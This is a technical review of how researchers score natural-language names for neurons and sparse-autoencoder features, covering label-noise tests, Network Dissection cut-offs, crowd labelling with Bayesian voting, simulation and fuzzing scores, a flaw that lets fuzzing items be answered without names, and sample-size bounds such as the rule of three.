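Selectivity never falls when a researcher adds labels, because B can't shrink and A stays the same. Sensitivity stays about the same when labels disappear at random, because B and Y shrink by about the same proportion. Small chance differences make sensitivity fall for roughly half the neurons and rise or stay level for the rest.

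Most of the other failures involve rare features. Suppose 100 inputs out of 100,000 show a feature, and the neuron is active on exactly those. A researcher then wrongly adds the label to 100 other inputs. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree, drops only from 100% to 99.9%, because the neuron is inactive and the label is absent on nearly all inputs. Intersection over union drops from 1 to 0.5, and would do so however rare the feature was. This especially matters for sparse autoencoder features, because training keeps them inactive on most inputs.

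The area under the ROC curve has the same weakness. When the name is used to predict the neuron's activity, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen active input has a more confident label than a randomly chosen inactive one, counting ties as half. A hundred false labels among 99,900 inactive inputs hardly change this probability. When the neuron is used to predict the label, the area compares activations on inputs with and without the feature. The mean activation difference also compares these groups, by subtracting one average from the other. Missing labels have little effect on either comparison. If half the labels for a rare feature are missing, the average activation on the remaining labelled inputs stays about the same, and the inputs that lost their labels have little effect on the much larger group they join.

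*LINE* (2026) still uses these scores, through a benchmark called CoSy. CoSy compares a neuron's activations on images generated from its name with its activations on ordinary photographs, and reports the area under the ROC curve and the mean activation difference. Some of the ordinary photographs will also show the feature without being labelled for it, so it helps that these scores hardly change when labels are missing. The drawback is that "dog" can score as well as "pet" for a neuron that responds to pets in general.

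Real mistakes follow the meanings of words, so randomly damaged labels may not imitate them well. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng checked this by using ImageNet's hierarchy of categories to replace a category with a real subcategory or a broader one, and the same five scores passed. However, these passes are based on averages. For the final layer of one network that classifies scenes, F1 and intersection over union fell for only 57% of neurons when labels were missing, while correlation fell for 99%.

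A score can also pass both tests and still have a serious flaw. Cosine similarity is the same as correlation without the subtraction of averages:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢyᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ²)

For the pets neuron, "pet" has a cosine similarity of 1 and "animal" has 0.71. If we add 1 to all six activations, "pet" drops to 0.89 and "animal" rises to 0.95, although the neuron distinguishes pets from other animals as well as before. The next layer could cancel the added constant, so it has no bearing on what the neuron detects. When Oikarinen, Yan and Weng made this change to neurons with known names, cosine similarity became almost useless for finding the right name, and none of the other scores changed. They recommend correlation instead.

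### Why mixing top and random inputs biases the score

Many researchers label only a neuron's top inputs and a few random ones, rather than a whole dataset. They include the top inputs because a small random sample would probably contain no examples of a rare feature.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write names for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each name to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, five containing top activations and five chosen at random. The name's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* how a bad name could score well. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its name is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the name fits them. It fails only if at least one of the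 five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the probability of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. So the name will almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron is inactive on half of what the name covers.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 names that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they collected sentences that fitted the name and sentences that activated the neuron. On average, 64% of the sentences that fitted the name activated the neuron, and 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron fitted the name. For example, a neuron named "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F1 was 0.56. Randomly assigned names got zero, so the names did contain information about the neurons. Among these 300 names, however, a higher original score did not indicate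 a better F1.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng measured the bias with a larger mixture of 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 chosen at random. For a simulated neuron whose feature appears in one input in 1,000, the extra labels test adds a false label to about one other input in 1,000. The 25 random inputs have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one of these, and the score fell in 2.7% of their trials. When they used all the inputs, correlation fell in every trial.

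Researchers can oversample active inputs as long as they correct for it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) choose an image more often if it activates the neuron strongly and an automatic labeller gives the feature a high probability. If an image x has probability p(x) under plain random sampling and q(x) under their scheme, they multiply its contribution to the averages and the correlation by p(x)/q(x). The OpenAI team made the same correction when they weighted each activation band by how common it is in ImageNet.

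Another approach is to choose inputs that don't activate the neuron but are more likely to expose a name that is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each feature's name on up to 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. A separate, harder test replaces the random passages with ones that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. For the neuron that activates on "2000", such passages might well contain "2001". EleutherAI tried this two years earlier, reasoning that random counterexamples reveal little about whether a name is too broad.

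### Network Dissection and the choice of cut-off

Scoring neurons against labelled images goes back to *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). The paper combined several existing datasets into one called Broden, with more than 1,000 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, so a researcher knows which pixels in a photograph show a cat and which of those show its leg.

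For each channel, Bau and colleagues found the activation that only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset exceed. They enlarged the channel's activation map to the size of the image and kept the regions above this cut-off. For each label, they then calculated the intersection over union between these regions and the pixels with that label, counting pixels across the whole dataset. They named the channel after the label with the highest score and counted it as a detector if that score was above 0.04.

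The threshold of 0.04 is very low partly because the cut-off counts a channel as active on only 0.5% of pixels. If a label covers 10% of all pixels and the channel's active 0.5% lies entirely inside it, the intersection over union is only about 0.05. A label that covers more than an eighth of all pixels could hardly reach 0.04, however well it described the channel. Bau and colleagues also had evidence that the scores were meaningful. When they replaced the 256 channels of one AlexNet layer with random mixtures of the same channels, the number of different labels with a detector fell by 80%. However, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of channels pass 0.04 even in ResNet, the network that Bau and colleagues considered most interpretable.

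The labels limit the method too. A channel that detects something absent from Broden will score badly, and Broden has no category for simple shapes such as a curve at a particular angle. Bau and colleagues named one AlexNet channel "crosswalk", while a person had called it "horizontal lines".

Choosing a different cut-off can change the name as well as the score. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divided the activations of each channel in the last layer of ResNet-18 into five ranges and found the best name for each range, using up to three labels per name, such as "black or blue or grey". Channel 455 responded to streets in all five ranges, in more specific settings as the activation rose. For channel 368, the names in different ranges included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. La Rosa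 and colleagues judged that about 85% of the 128 channels they inspected had unrelated names in different ranges. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations had put the figure at 31%.

The least informative names scored highest in this experiment. Intersection over union averaged 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest, but the names in the lowest range were mostly combinations of common colours, and untrained networks produced the same kind of name. Large regions can score higher by chance alone. If a channel is active on half of all pixels and an unrelated label covers half of them, they share a quarter of the pixels and together cover three-quarters, so the intersection over union is 0.33. If each covers 1%, chance gives only 0.005. Correlation would be zero in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it when comparing names for common and rare features.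 Longer names also inflate intersection over union. Allowing three labels instead of one raised the average from 0.05 to 0.08 at the usual cut-off, but did little to improve La Rosa and colleagues' other measures.

### Graded responses

A cut-off also discards the difference between a weak response and a strong one. To see how much this matters, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used units whose correct names they already knew, mostly from final layers. They scored every neuron with every name and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Over ten settings, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 and intersection over union both averaged 0.81, and selectivity averaged 0.67. They suggest that cut-offs lose information and that no single cut-off suits every neuron. Neurons in the middle of a network may behave differently, so this result is weaker evidence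 than the label tests. Some recent work has adopted correlation. *DUNE* (2026), for example, chooses one name for each unit, uses it to predict the unit's activations on new images, and reports the correlation with the real ones.

But a correlation below 1 is hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the inputs that show its feature, 11% of the total, and that its activations on them follow an exponential distribution, as those of 3b:379 do. The name is perfect, and so are selectivity, sensitivity, intersection over union and F1. If p is the share of inputs that activate the neuron, the correlation is

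r = √((1 − p) / (2 − p)) = 0.69

The correlation falls short of 1 because a label of 0 or 1 doesn't capture differences between weak and strong responses. The wrong name "dog" had almost the same correlation, 0.71, with the pets neuron. Graded labels, such as the OpenAI team's separate classes for curves and imperfect curves, would raise the first correlation if the stronger responses go with the clearer curves. A researcher can also report selectivity and sensitivity at several cut-offs, which would show that "dog" misses part of what activates the neuron.

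### A high score can fit many neurons

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. Scores are also only estimates, and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives limits on how far they can be from the true value. Even if the exact score were 1, the name might fit other neurons equally well.

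In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined the names that human experts had given to 722 sparse autoencoder features from two language models. The experts used only 235 different names, and they gave 101 features the name "plural nouns". Their notes show differences that this name leaves out, such as that some of these features activated in algebra and others in scientific writing or in several languages. McCann proposes testing a name on pairs of passages, where one passage activates the named feature but not a similar feature, and the other does the reverse. If the name fits both features equally well, using it to choose the passage that activates the named feature will give the right answer only half the time.

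McCann did not run this test. A shared name can be accurate, since all 101 features may respond to plural nouns, but whether it is specific enough depends on how the researcher will use it. "Curve" correctly describes all ten curve detectors in layer 3b, but a researcher also needs to know the orientation each one detects to predict which of them will respond to a particular photograph.

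## Labelling more inputs than one person can read

Scoring a name requires a label for every input, and labels take much longer to produce than activations. The OpenAI team's labeller sorted a little over 800 images to test one name for one neuron. Doing the same for all 480 channels of layer 3b would mean sorting almost 400,000 images.

Some researchers pay crowd workers to label images, and some use language models to label passages of text. Others generate new inputs from the name, so they know the label in advance.

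### Paying a crowd to label images

*Beyond Top Activations* estimates that labelling ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to test one name for one neuron would cost about $600, and that testing a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million. It reduces this cost by choosing more informative images and learning more from each rating.

A random sample wastes most of the ratings. If a feature appears in one image in 1,000, as each ImageNet category does in the validation set, 180 random images have an 84% chance of containing no example of it. The images that affect a correlation most are those where the activation and the label are both far from average. Ideally, then, the chance of choosing an image x would be proportional to

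|(a(x) − ā) × (c(x) − c̄)|

where a is the activation, c is the label, and ā and c̄ are their averages. Nobody knows c before people have rated the image, so the researchers used a guess from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text. They then mixed this guided choice g(x) with plain random sampling p(x):

q(x) = 0.8 × g(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

The random part gives every image some chance of being selected, including examples that SigLIP fails to recognise. It also keeps q at or above a fifth of p, so the correcting weight p(x)/q(x) can't exceed 5 and no single image can dominate the result.

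Guided sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognises the feature. With 180 images per neuron, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for features that SigLIP detected almost perfectly, but was still 27% for features that it detected little better than chance.

The ratings are also unreliable. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, each rater saw a name and 15 images and selected the images that fitted the name. The researchers estimated that raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If a feature is rare, most of the images selected by a majority vote can then be wrong. Suppose 10 images out of 1,000 show the feature and three people rate each one, making independent mistakes at this rate. The majority will find about 9 of the 10, but it will also wrongly select about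 133 of the other 990 images.

Instead of counting votes, the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the feature is present. If k of m raters select an image, e is their error rate and b is the probability of the feature before anyone votes, then

P(present) = b(1 − e)ᵏeᵐ⁻ᵏ / [b(1 − e)ᵏeᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − b)eᵏ(1 − e)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

With an error rate of 23%, three votes give these probabilities:

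| Raters who selected the image | Majority vote | Probability if b = 5% | Probability if b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Present | 66% | 97% |
| 2 of 3 | Present | 15% | 77% |
| 1 of 3 | Absent | 2% | 23% |
| 0 of 3 | Absent | 0.1% | 3% |

Either b is 5% for every image, or SigLIP supplies a different value for each one. This method cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third. Together with guided sampling, it made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The researchers tested the combination on ten ResNet-50 neurons, with nine raters for each image and ImageNet's own labels as the correct answers.

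The main study covered 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in ViT-B-16, an image classifier with a different design. Five automatic methods each named every neuron, and three raters judged 180 images for each name. Testing all 1,000 names cost $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 using random sampling and majority votes.

Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2024, performed best, but its average correlation was only about 0.2. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of several labels, but here it was limited to one. The researchers think it did well because it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD, two newer methods that rely on language models, did no better than simpler ones, partly because they used the most activating images and produced labels that were too specific.

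Linear Explanations' lead is less secure than the ranking suggests, because SigLIP was involved at almost every stage. Linear Explanations used a SigLIP model to choose its names, and the researchers used SigLIP to select the five methods, guide the sampling and supply the starting probabilities. A name that fits SigLIP's mistakes could therefore get an unfair advantage. When the researchers replaced SigLIP's starting probabilities with a flat 5%, Linear Explanations still had the highest average, but its lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, shrank from about 0.07 to less than 0.02. On ViT-B-16, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

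Better raters would also help. On the ten test neurons, the crowd's agreement was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers rated a sample of the same material and reached 0.77. For small budgets, however, human raters may not be worth the money. SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than the human study, and people clearly outperformed it only with many more ratings per neuron.

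### Predicting activations from a name

A language model can read a neuron's name and judge a passage of text against it, so researchers who study language models began automating the whole test early on. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) produced the names for GPT-2 XL's neurons that later studies have used as a benchmark.

Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* uses the term "explainer" for the model that writes the names and "simulator" for the model that predicts activations from them. GPT-4 did both jobs. As the simulator, it predicted a value for each token, which is a word or a piece of one.

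Simulation tests graded responses without human labels. But the score depends on the simulator as well as the name, so a poor simulator can make a good name look bad. Chen (2026) showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the score also combines the skill of recognising which passages activate the neuron with the skill of identifying which words are responsible. Because the test mixes top passages with random ones, a simulator can get credit for the first skill even if it lacks the second.

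Chen separated these skills with the formula

r = r_w × √(1 − h²) × √(1 − ĥ²) + r_b × h × ĥ

Here r is the name's score, r_w is the correlation between predicted and real activations within passages, and r_b is the correlation between their averages over each passage. The number h is the square root of the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and ĥ is the same quantity for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token in a passage the passage's true average has r_b and ĥ equal to 1, so its score is h.

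On 400 neurons from OpenAI's dataset, h averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160. So someone who knew each passage's average activation, but nothing about its words, would have outscored GPT-4. Nobody has those averages without running the network, but OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first, and a rule that predicts activity on the first five scored 0.227. This means that a modest simulation score is weak evidence that the name identifies the right words. It doesn't suggest that GPT-4 used a shortcut, because Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data and GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages.

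### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses tests that take less, because a language model only has to answer yes or no. In detection, the model receives the feature's name and a whole passage, and predicts whether the passage would activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the name.

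Suppose a feature's name is "days of the week" and a passage reads "The shop closes early on Wednesday because of the match." In detection, the model should answer yes because the passage contains a day. In fuzzing, it should answer yes if "Wednesday" is marked and no if "match" is marked. The answer in fuzzing depends on particular words, so fuzzing is closer to simulation, as *Group-SAE* (2024) notes.

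Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active items the model labels yes and the share of inactive items it labels no. A model that always answers yes scores 1 on the active items and 0 on the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its software would cost $1,300 using the language model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

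These tests have also helped researchers produce better names. In experiments on the language model Gemma 2 9B, names written from examples across the whole range of activation scored significantly higher than names written only from top examples. In the same study, control features from an autoencoder with random weights scored about 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing.

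That control is only partly reassuring. Chen cites Heap and colleagues (2026), who found that automatic scores were also high for autoencoders trained on language models with random weights. A good score therefore doesn't show that the language model learned anything, because the feature may just follow a simple pattern in the text.

A low score is ambiguous too. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that these methods make it hard to separate the quality of the name from that of the feature. A feature with a clear meaning will score badly if the explainer describes it badly. Using one model both to write the names and to judge the passages, as *Group-SAE* did with Gemini 2.0 Flash, can also hide problems. If the model gives a vague name the same specific meaning in both steps, the name will score better than it would with a human reader.

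### Writing new inputs to fit the name

Random passages rarely contain the near misses that would expose a bad name, so Huang and colleagues created new sentences to test 300 names for GPT-2 XL neurons. They drew these names from the 1,700 or so highest-scoring ones, the top 0.6% of OpenAI's dataset.

They treated each name as a claim about a set of words and phrases. To check sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the name and put each into a sentence. To check selectivity, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, then asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the name. They inspected the results by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences were valid. Most of the errors involved names about spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't process individual letters, so for those names they used a simple text-matching program instead.

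The names had an average F1 of 0.56. Neurons sometimes failed to respond to inputs that fit their names, and sometimes responded to inputs that didn't. One neuron, named for the word "most" and words related to comparison, responded to "most people" but not to "the most talented artist". Another, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, responded to "themselves" but not to "herself", and also responded in a sentence about twisting a doorknob.

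Choosing neurons with similar names made very little difference once Huang and colleagues combined 16 of them. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the named feature from the neurons' activations. With one neuron, its F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a randomly chosen neuron. With 16 neurons, its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random ones.

This test is demanding because any activation above zero counts as a response, so a weak response to an unrelated word counts as much as a strong one. By this standard, "curve" might also look like a poor name for 3b:379. Some names are also too vague to have a definite set of examples. Huang and colleagues point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, so a researcher has to interpret the name before testing it. They removed ambiguous sentences from the test, so its error rates don't include errors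 caused by vagueness.

### Making pictures from a name

For image networks, an image generator can do the same job. Ji and colleagues used one to compare the descriptions "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". They measured the activation rate, which is the share of generated pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the photographs in the probing dataset. If the pictures had nothing to do with the neuron and otherwise resembled those photographs, the rate would be about 1%.

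For ResNet-50, names from their method had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. However, the comparison favours their method, because they calculated an initial average, discarded every name that fell below it, and averaged the rest. Without this verification step, their rate was 72.9%, so discarding weak names accounts for almost half of the improvement. Their method also leaves out neurons whose strong responses don't stand out enough from their typical ones, and these neurons are probably harder to name.

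Discarding names that fail a test is sensible, since a researcher may prefer no name to a wrong one. But the higher average then covers only the names that passed, so a researcher would also need to know how many neurons each method left unnamed to compare the methods fairly.

The activation rate measures only sensitivity at a high cut-off, so "dog" could get a perfect rate for a neuron that responds to all pets.

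The result also depends on how well the generator can draw the named feature. Ji and colleagues repeated the test with a network trained on satellite images, which differ greatly in viewpoint and texture from the generator's pictures. Compared with a similar network trained on ordinary scenes, their method's average rate fell from 84.4% to 75.5%, and CLIP-Dissect's fell from 56.9% to 43.2%. A low rate can therefore mean that the generator drew the wrong thing, so a person should look at some of the pictures before rejecting the name.

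### Neurons that need several names

No single short name will predict a polysemantic neuron's activations well, so Ji and colleagues crop the neuron's top 20 images to the areas that activate it most, group similar crops, and name and test each group separately.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) developed a similar approach for language models in *NeuronScope*. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of the passages that activate a neuron most. It then splits these into single conditions, and a clustering program groups those with similar meanings. GPT-4o rewrites each group's name in up to five rounds. In each round it proposes eight new versions, and a simulator scores them against the neuron's activations on text not used to write the original descriptions.

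Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. They found an average of two to six groups per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Rewriting the names raised the average correlation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

The repeated scoring gives GPT-4o information that it would not get from one set of top examples, but it can also exaggerate the improvement. The method may score as many as 40 versions of a name on the same passages, so the highest score may be partly due to chance. Testing the final name on passages not used to choose it would remove this doubt. Both versions of the method split the neuron's behaviour into the same groups, so the comparison measures the benefit of rewriting names, not of giving a neuron several names.

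Some of the meanings that NeuronScope lists separately may be the same. For example, an earlier method had named one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B after particular American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gave it three names: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a town with a university, so it fits all three. The names look more like a narrow, a medium and a broad guess about one function than evidence of three functions. To choose between them, a researcher could write sentences about towns with no well-known institution and see whether the neuron responds.

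### High scores without reading the name

Fuzzing is supposed to measure whether a name helps a language model recognise the right words. In October 2026, Chen reported that many standard fuzzing items can be answered correctly without the name, or even the text.

Chen examined 1,001 test runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features with their names and scores. The runs covered 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. In each run, a language model read a feature's name and judged passages with some tokens marked. Chen compared the models with a simple rule that answers yes whenever the token at the centre of the passage is marked. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models averaged 0.838.

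The clue comes from how the software prepares the passages. To make an active item, it cuts out 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which puts that activation on the ninth token. In Chen's sample, 91.3% of active passages had their peak there. The software then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, so the mark on the peak usually falls in the centre.

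An inactive passage has no peak, so the software marks tokens at random positions. But it resets its random number generator to the same starting value each time, so the same positions keep coming up, and they almost never include the centre. The software also marks more tokens in inactive passages, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active ones. A rule based only on the number of marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969.

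Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version of the software had produced them. A mistake would affect the positions of the marks in inactive passages. If those positions had been completely random, the centre rule would have averaged 0.880, which is still above the language models' average, but it would have scored higher than they did on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions.

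Other sets of test items have different clues:

| Test items | Rule that ignores the name | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 1,001 runs | Is the centre token marked? | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 1,001 runs | How many tokens are marked? | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 27 newer runs | How many tokens are marked? | 0.981 | 0.794 |
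| Built with EleutherAI's current software | Is one particular token unmarked? | 0.978 | Not measured |

The newer Gemma runs use longer passages in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the centre rule does little better than chance on them, but the number of marks still distinguishes active passages from inactive ones. EleutherAI's current software, delphi, no longer centres passages by default, but it marks the same position in every inactive passage and in only 4.3% of active ones. Chen also found that delphi uses the same random starting value to choose the examples for writing a name and the examples for testing it. For every feature, 10 of the 50 test passages were also among the examples used to write the name.

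These rules work because the marks follow different patterns in active and inactive passages. Let D be the total variation distance between the two patterns, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The highest balanced accuracy that any rule can reach by looking only at the marks is

(1 + D) / 2

If the patterns are identical, the limit is 0.5, and a model can do better only by using the text. The centre rule's score of 0.979 requires a distance of at least 0.958, so the marks in the reconstructed items were almost completely different.

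The language models do not seem to have followed the centre rule, though the evidence comes from only 16 items, which is too few to be sure. These were the items on which the rule gave the wrong answer, out of all those that three models had each judged for an initial set of 50 features. In 11 of them, the passage was active but its centre was unmarked, and each model correctly answered yes to 9 or 10. In the other five, the passage was inactive but its centre was marked, and all three models correctly answered no. The models did tend to score higher on features where the counting rule also did well, so they may have made some use of the number of marks.

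A model trained on such data is more likely to pick up the clues. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's stored passages to predict which tokens would activate a feature. With the names, its correlation on new features was 0.526. An identical network trained without names reached 0.438, 83% of that.

### Natural passages and shuffled names

If researchers stop centring passages on the peak activation, position no longer reveals where a feature is active. For each of 49 features, Chen took about ten 64-token passages from ordinary web text. Half contained an activation at a random position, and half were chosen at random. On these passages, the best rule that predicted activity at the same position for every feature had a correlation of only 0.015 with actual activity.

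Chen then gave the names to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and had it simulate the activations. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the correct names and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the names among features as a control. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation also fell, from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were using the names. Most of Jev's score came from predicting which tokens within a passage would activate the feature, rather than which passages would.

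These figures are correlations from simulation, so they can't be compared directly with the fuzzing accuracies of 0.838 and 0.979. Fuzzing needs a different remedy, because random passages would still have telltale marks. Chen proposes giving each inactive passage the marks of a randomly chosen active passage of the same length. Active and inactive passages would then have matching patterns of marks, so a rule based only on marks could do no better than guessing. Chen proved that this would work but did not build or score such a set.

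Anyone who recreates the natural passages also has to run the network the same way the original study did. GPT-2's activations change greatly if a special marker is missing from the start of the text. The typical correlation with Neuronpedia's stored activations was 0.978 when Chen included the marker and 0.082 when Chen left it out.

The study did not show that the clues change which features score highest. Chen tested this by having Jev simulate the same 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored passages. The average score there was 0.478, and 44 features scored lower on the natural passages. But the features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.732. The stored scores also followed the centre rule's scores, though less closely, at 0.512. This did not meet the criterion Chen had set before the analysis, which was to count the clue as harmful to the ranking only if the stored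 scores clearly followed the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed the natural scores.

So a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence by itself of how good a name is. Comparisons between features may still be useful, but this is uncertain because the test covered only one model and used simulation instead of fuzzing, and Chen did not check whether the test would have detected a partial change in the order. The lower scores on natural passages may also have other causes, since those passages were longer and included a larger share of random text.

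Chen also compared several names for each feature. For 36 of the 49 features, the name that scored best on the stored passages also scored best on the natural ones. But when Chen split one set of passages in half, the best-scoring name differed between the halves about as often as it had between the stored and natural passages. With only ten natural passages per feature, Jev's scores were too noisy to show whether the clue had changed which name scored best.

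## How many inputs are enough

How many inputs a test needs depends on which mistakes the researcher wants to rule out. A few hundred random inputs can expose a common mistake in the name given to a neuron, but a rare mistake may not turn up until the researcher has tried millions.

### When a test finds no exceptions

Suppose a researcher draws n inputs at random, checks the neuron's response to each against the feature the neuron is named for, and finds no exceptions. An exception is an input where the feature is present but the neuron doesn't respond, or where the neuron responds to something else. The true rate of exceptions could still be above zero, because a small sample easily misses rare ones.

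If the true rate is p, each input agrees with the name with probability 1 − p, and all n agree with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a neuron responds to none of n randomly chosen inputs, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true response rate is no higher than 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the rate p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is approximately 3/n.

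This rule of three is better known in medicine than in interpretability. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They applied it to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with as many as 4 such injuries per 1,000 operations or 12 per 100. These limits are worst cases, and a small series has a high limit because it includes few operations, even if the surgery was no more dangerous there.

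For 800 random inputs with no exceptions, the limit is 3/800, or about 0.4%. Because 3b:379 fires on only 11% of inputs, exceptions at that rate could make up 3.4% of its firings if they were all responses to something other than a curve. For n random inputs, the limit is about 4.7/n with one exception and about 6.3/n with two. These calculations don't apply to the OpenAI team's 800 images, because the team drew equal numbers from each band of activation. The labeller also found exceptions among them.

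The formula also works in reverse, for planning a test. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. For a neuron's name, at 95% confidence, the numbers are:

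| Exception rate to rule out | Random inputs needed, with no exceptions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

A sample of the size in the right-hand column also has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that occurs at the rate on the left. A researcher therefore needs about three million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a million. One million inputs would give only a 63% chance. Running three million images through InceptionV1 is easy, but labelling them for one name would cost about $36,000 at the crowd-work prices in *Beyond Top Activations*.

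*Curve Detectors* leaves open the possibility that neuron 3b:379 has a rare second function. If that function accounted for one firing in a thousand, a person would have to look at about 3,000 randomly chosen firings to have a 95% chance of seeing an example of it. That is nearly four times as many images as the labeller sorted.

All these figures assume that the researcher samples independently and at random from the distribution of interest. Eight hundred overlapping patches from one photograph don't count as 800 independent inputs. If the sample comes from ImageNet, the limit applies only to inputs like those in ImageNet. Physiologists have the same problem with far smaller samples, so they may know of only one thing a cell responds to when, by Waydo and colleagues' estimate, it responds to dozens of others.

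### Naming as training in reverse

The rule of three applies to a single name with no observed exceptions. Most names have some exceptions, and researchers often choose the name with the best score from a long list. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, addresses this situation. The same three researchers ran the missing and extra labels tests on 18 scores.

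Yan and colleagues treat naming a neuron as the reverse of training a classifier. In training, a computer searches for a network whose outputs match labels that people supplied, while in naming, a researcher searches for a name that matches a neuron in an existing network. Both searches pick whatever does best on a limited sample, so the result may have done well only by luck. Statisticians already had formulas for how far a classifier's score on its training data can differ from its score on new data, and Yan and colleagues adapted them to names.

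Their result concerns the gap between a name's measured score, on the probing dataset, and its true score, on the whole distribution. When the score is accuracy, the starting point is Hoeffding's inequality. For one name and n inputs, the probability that the gap is r or more is at most 2e^(−2nr²). With k names, the probability that at least one of them has such a gap is at most k times as large. If we set that total equal to δ, the risk of error that the researcher will accept, and solve for r, we get

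r = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k measured scores are then within r of their true values. This includes the winning name's score, even though the researcher chose that name because it scored high.

With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidate names and 95% confidence, ln(40,000) is 10.6, so r is √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.023. A winning name with a measured accuracy of 0.97 therefore has a true accuracy of at least 0.947. It may not be the best name on the list, but its true accuracy is at most 0.046 below the best, because its score could be up to 0.023 too high and the best name's score up to 0.023 too low.

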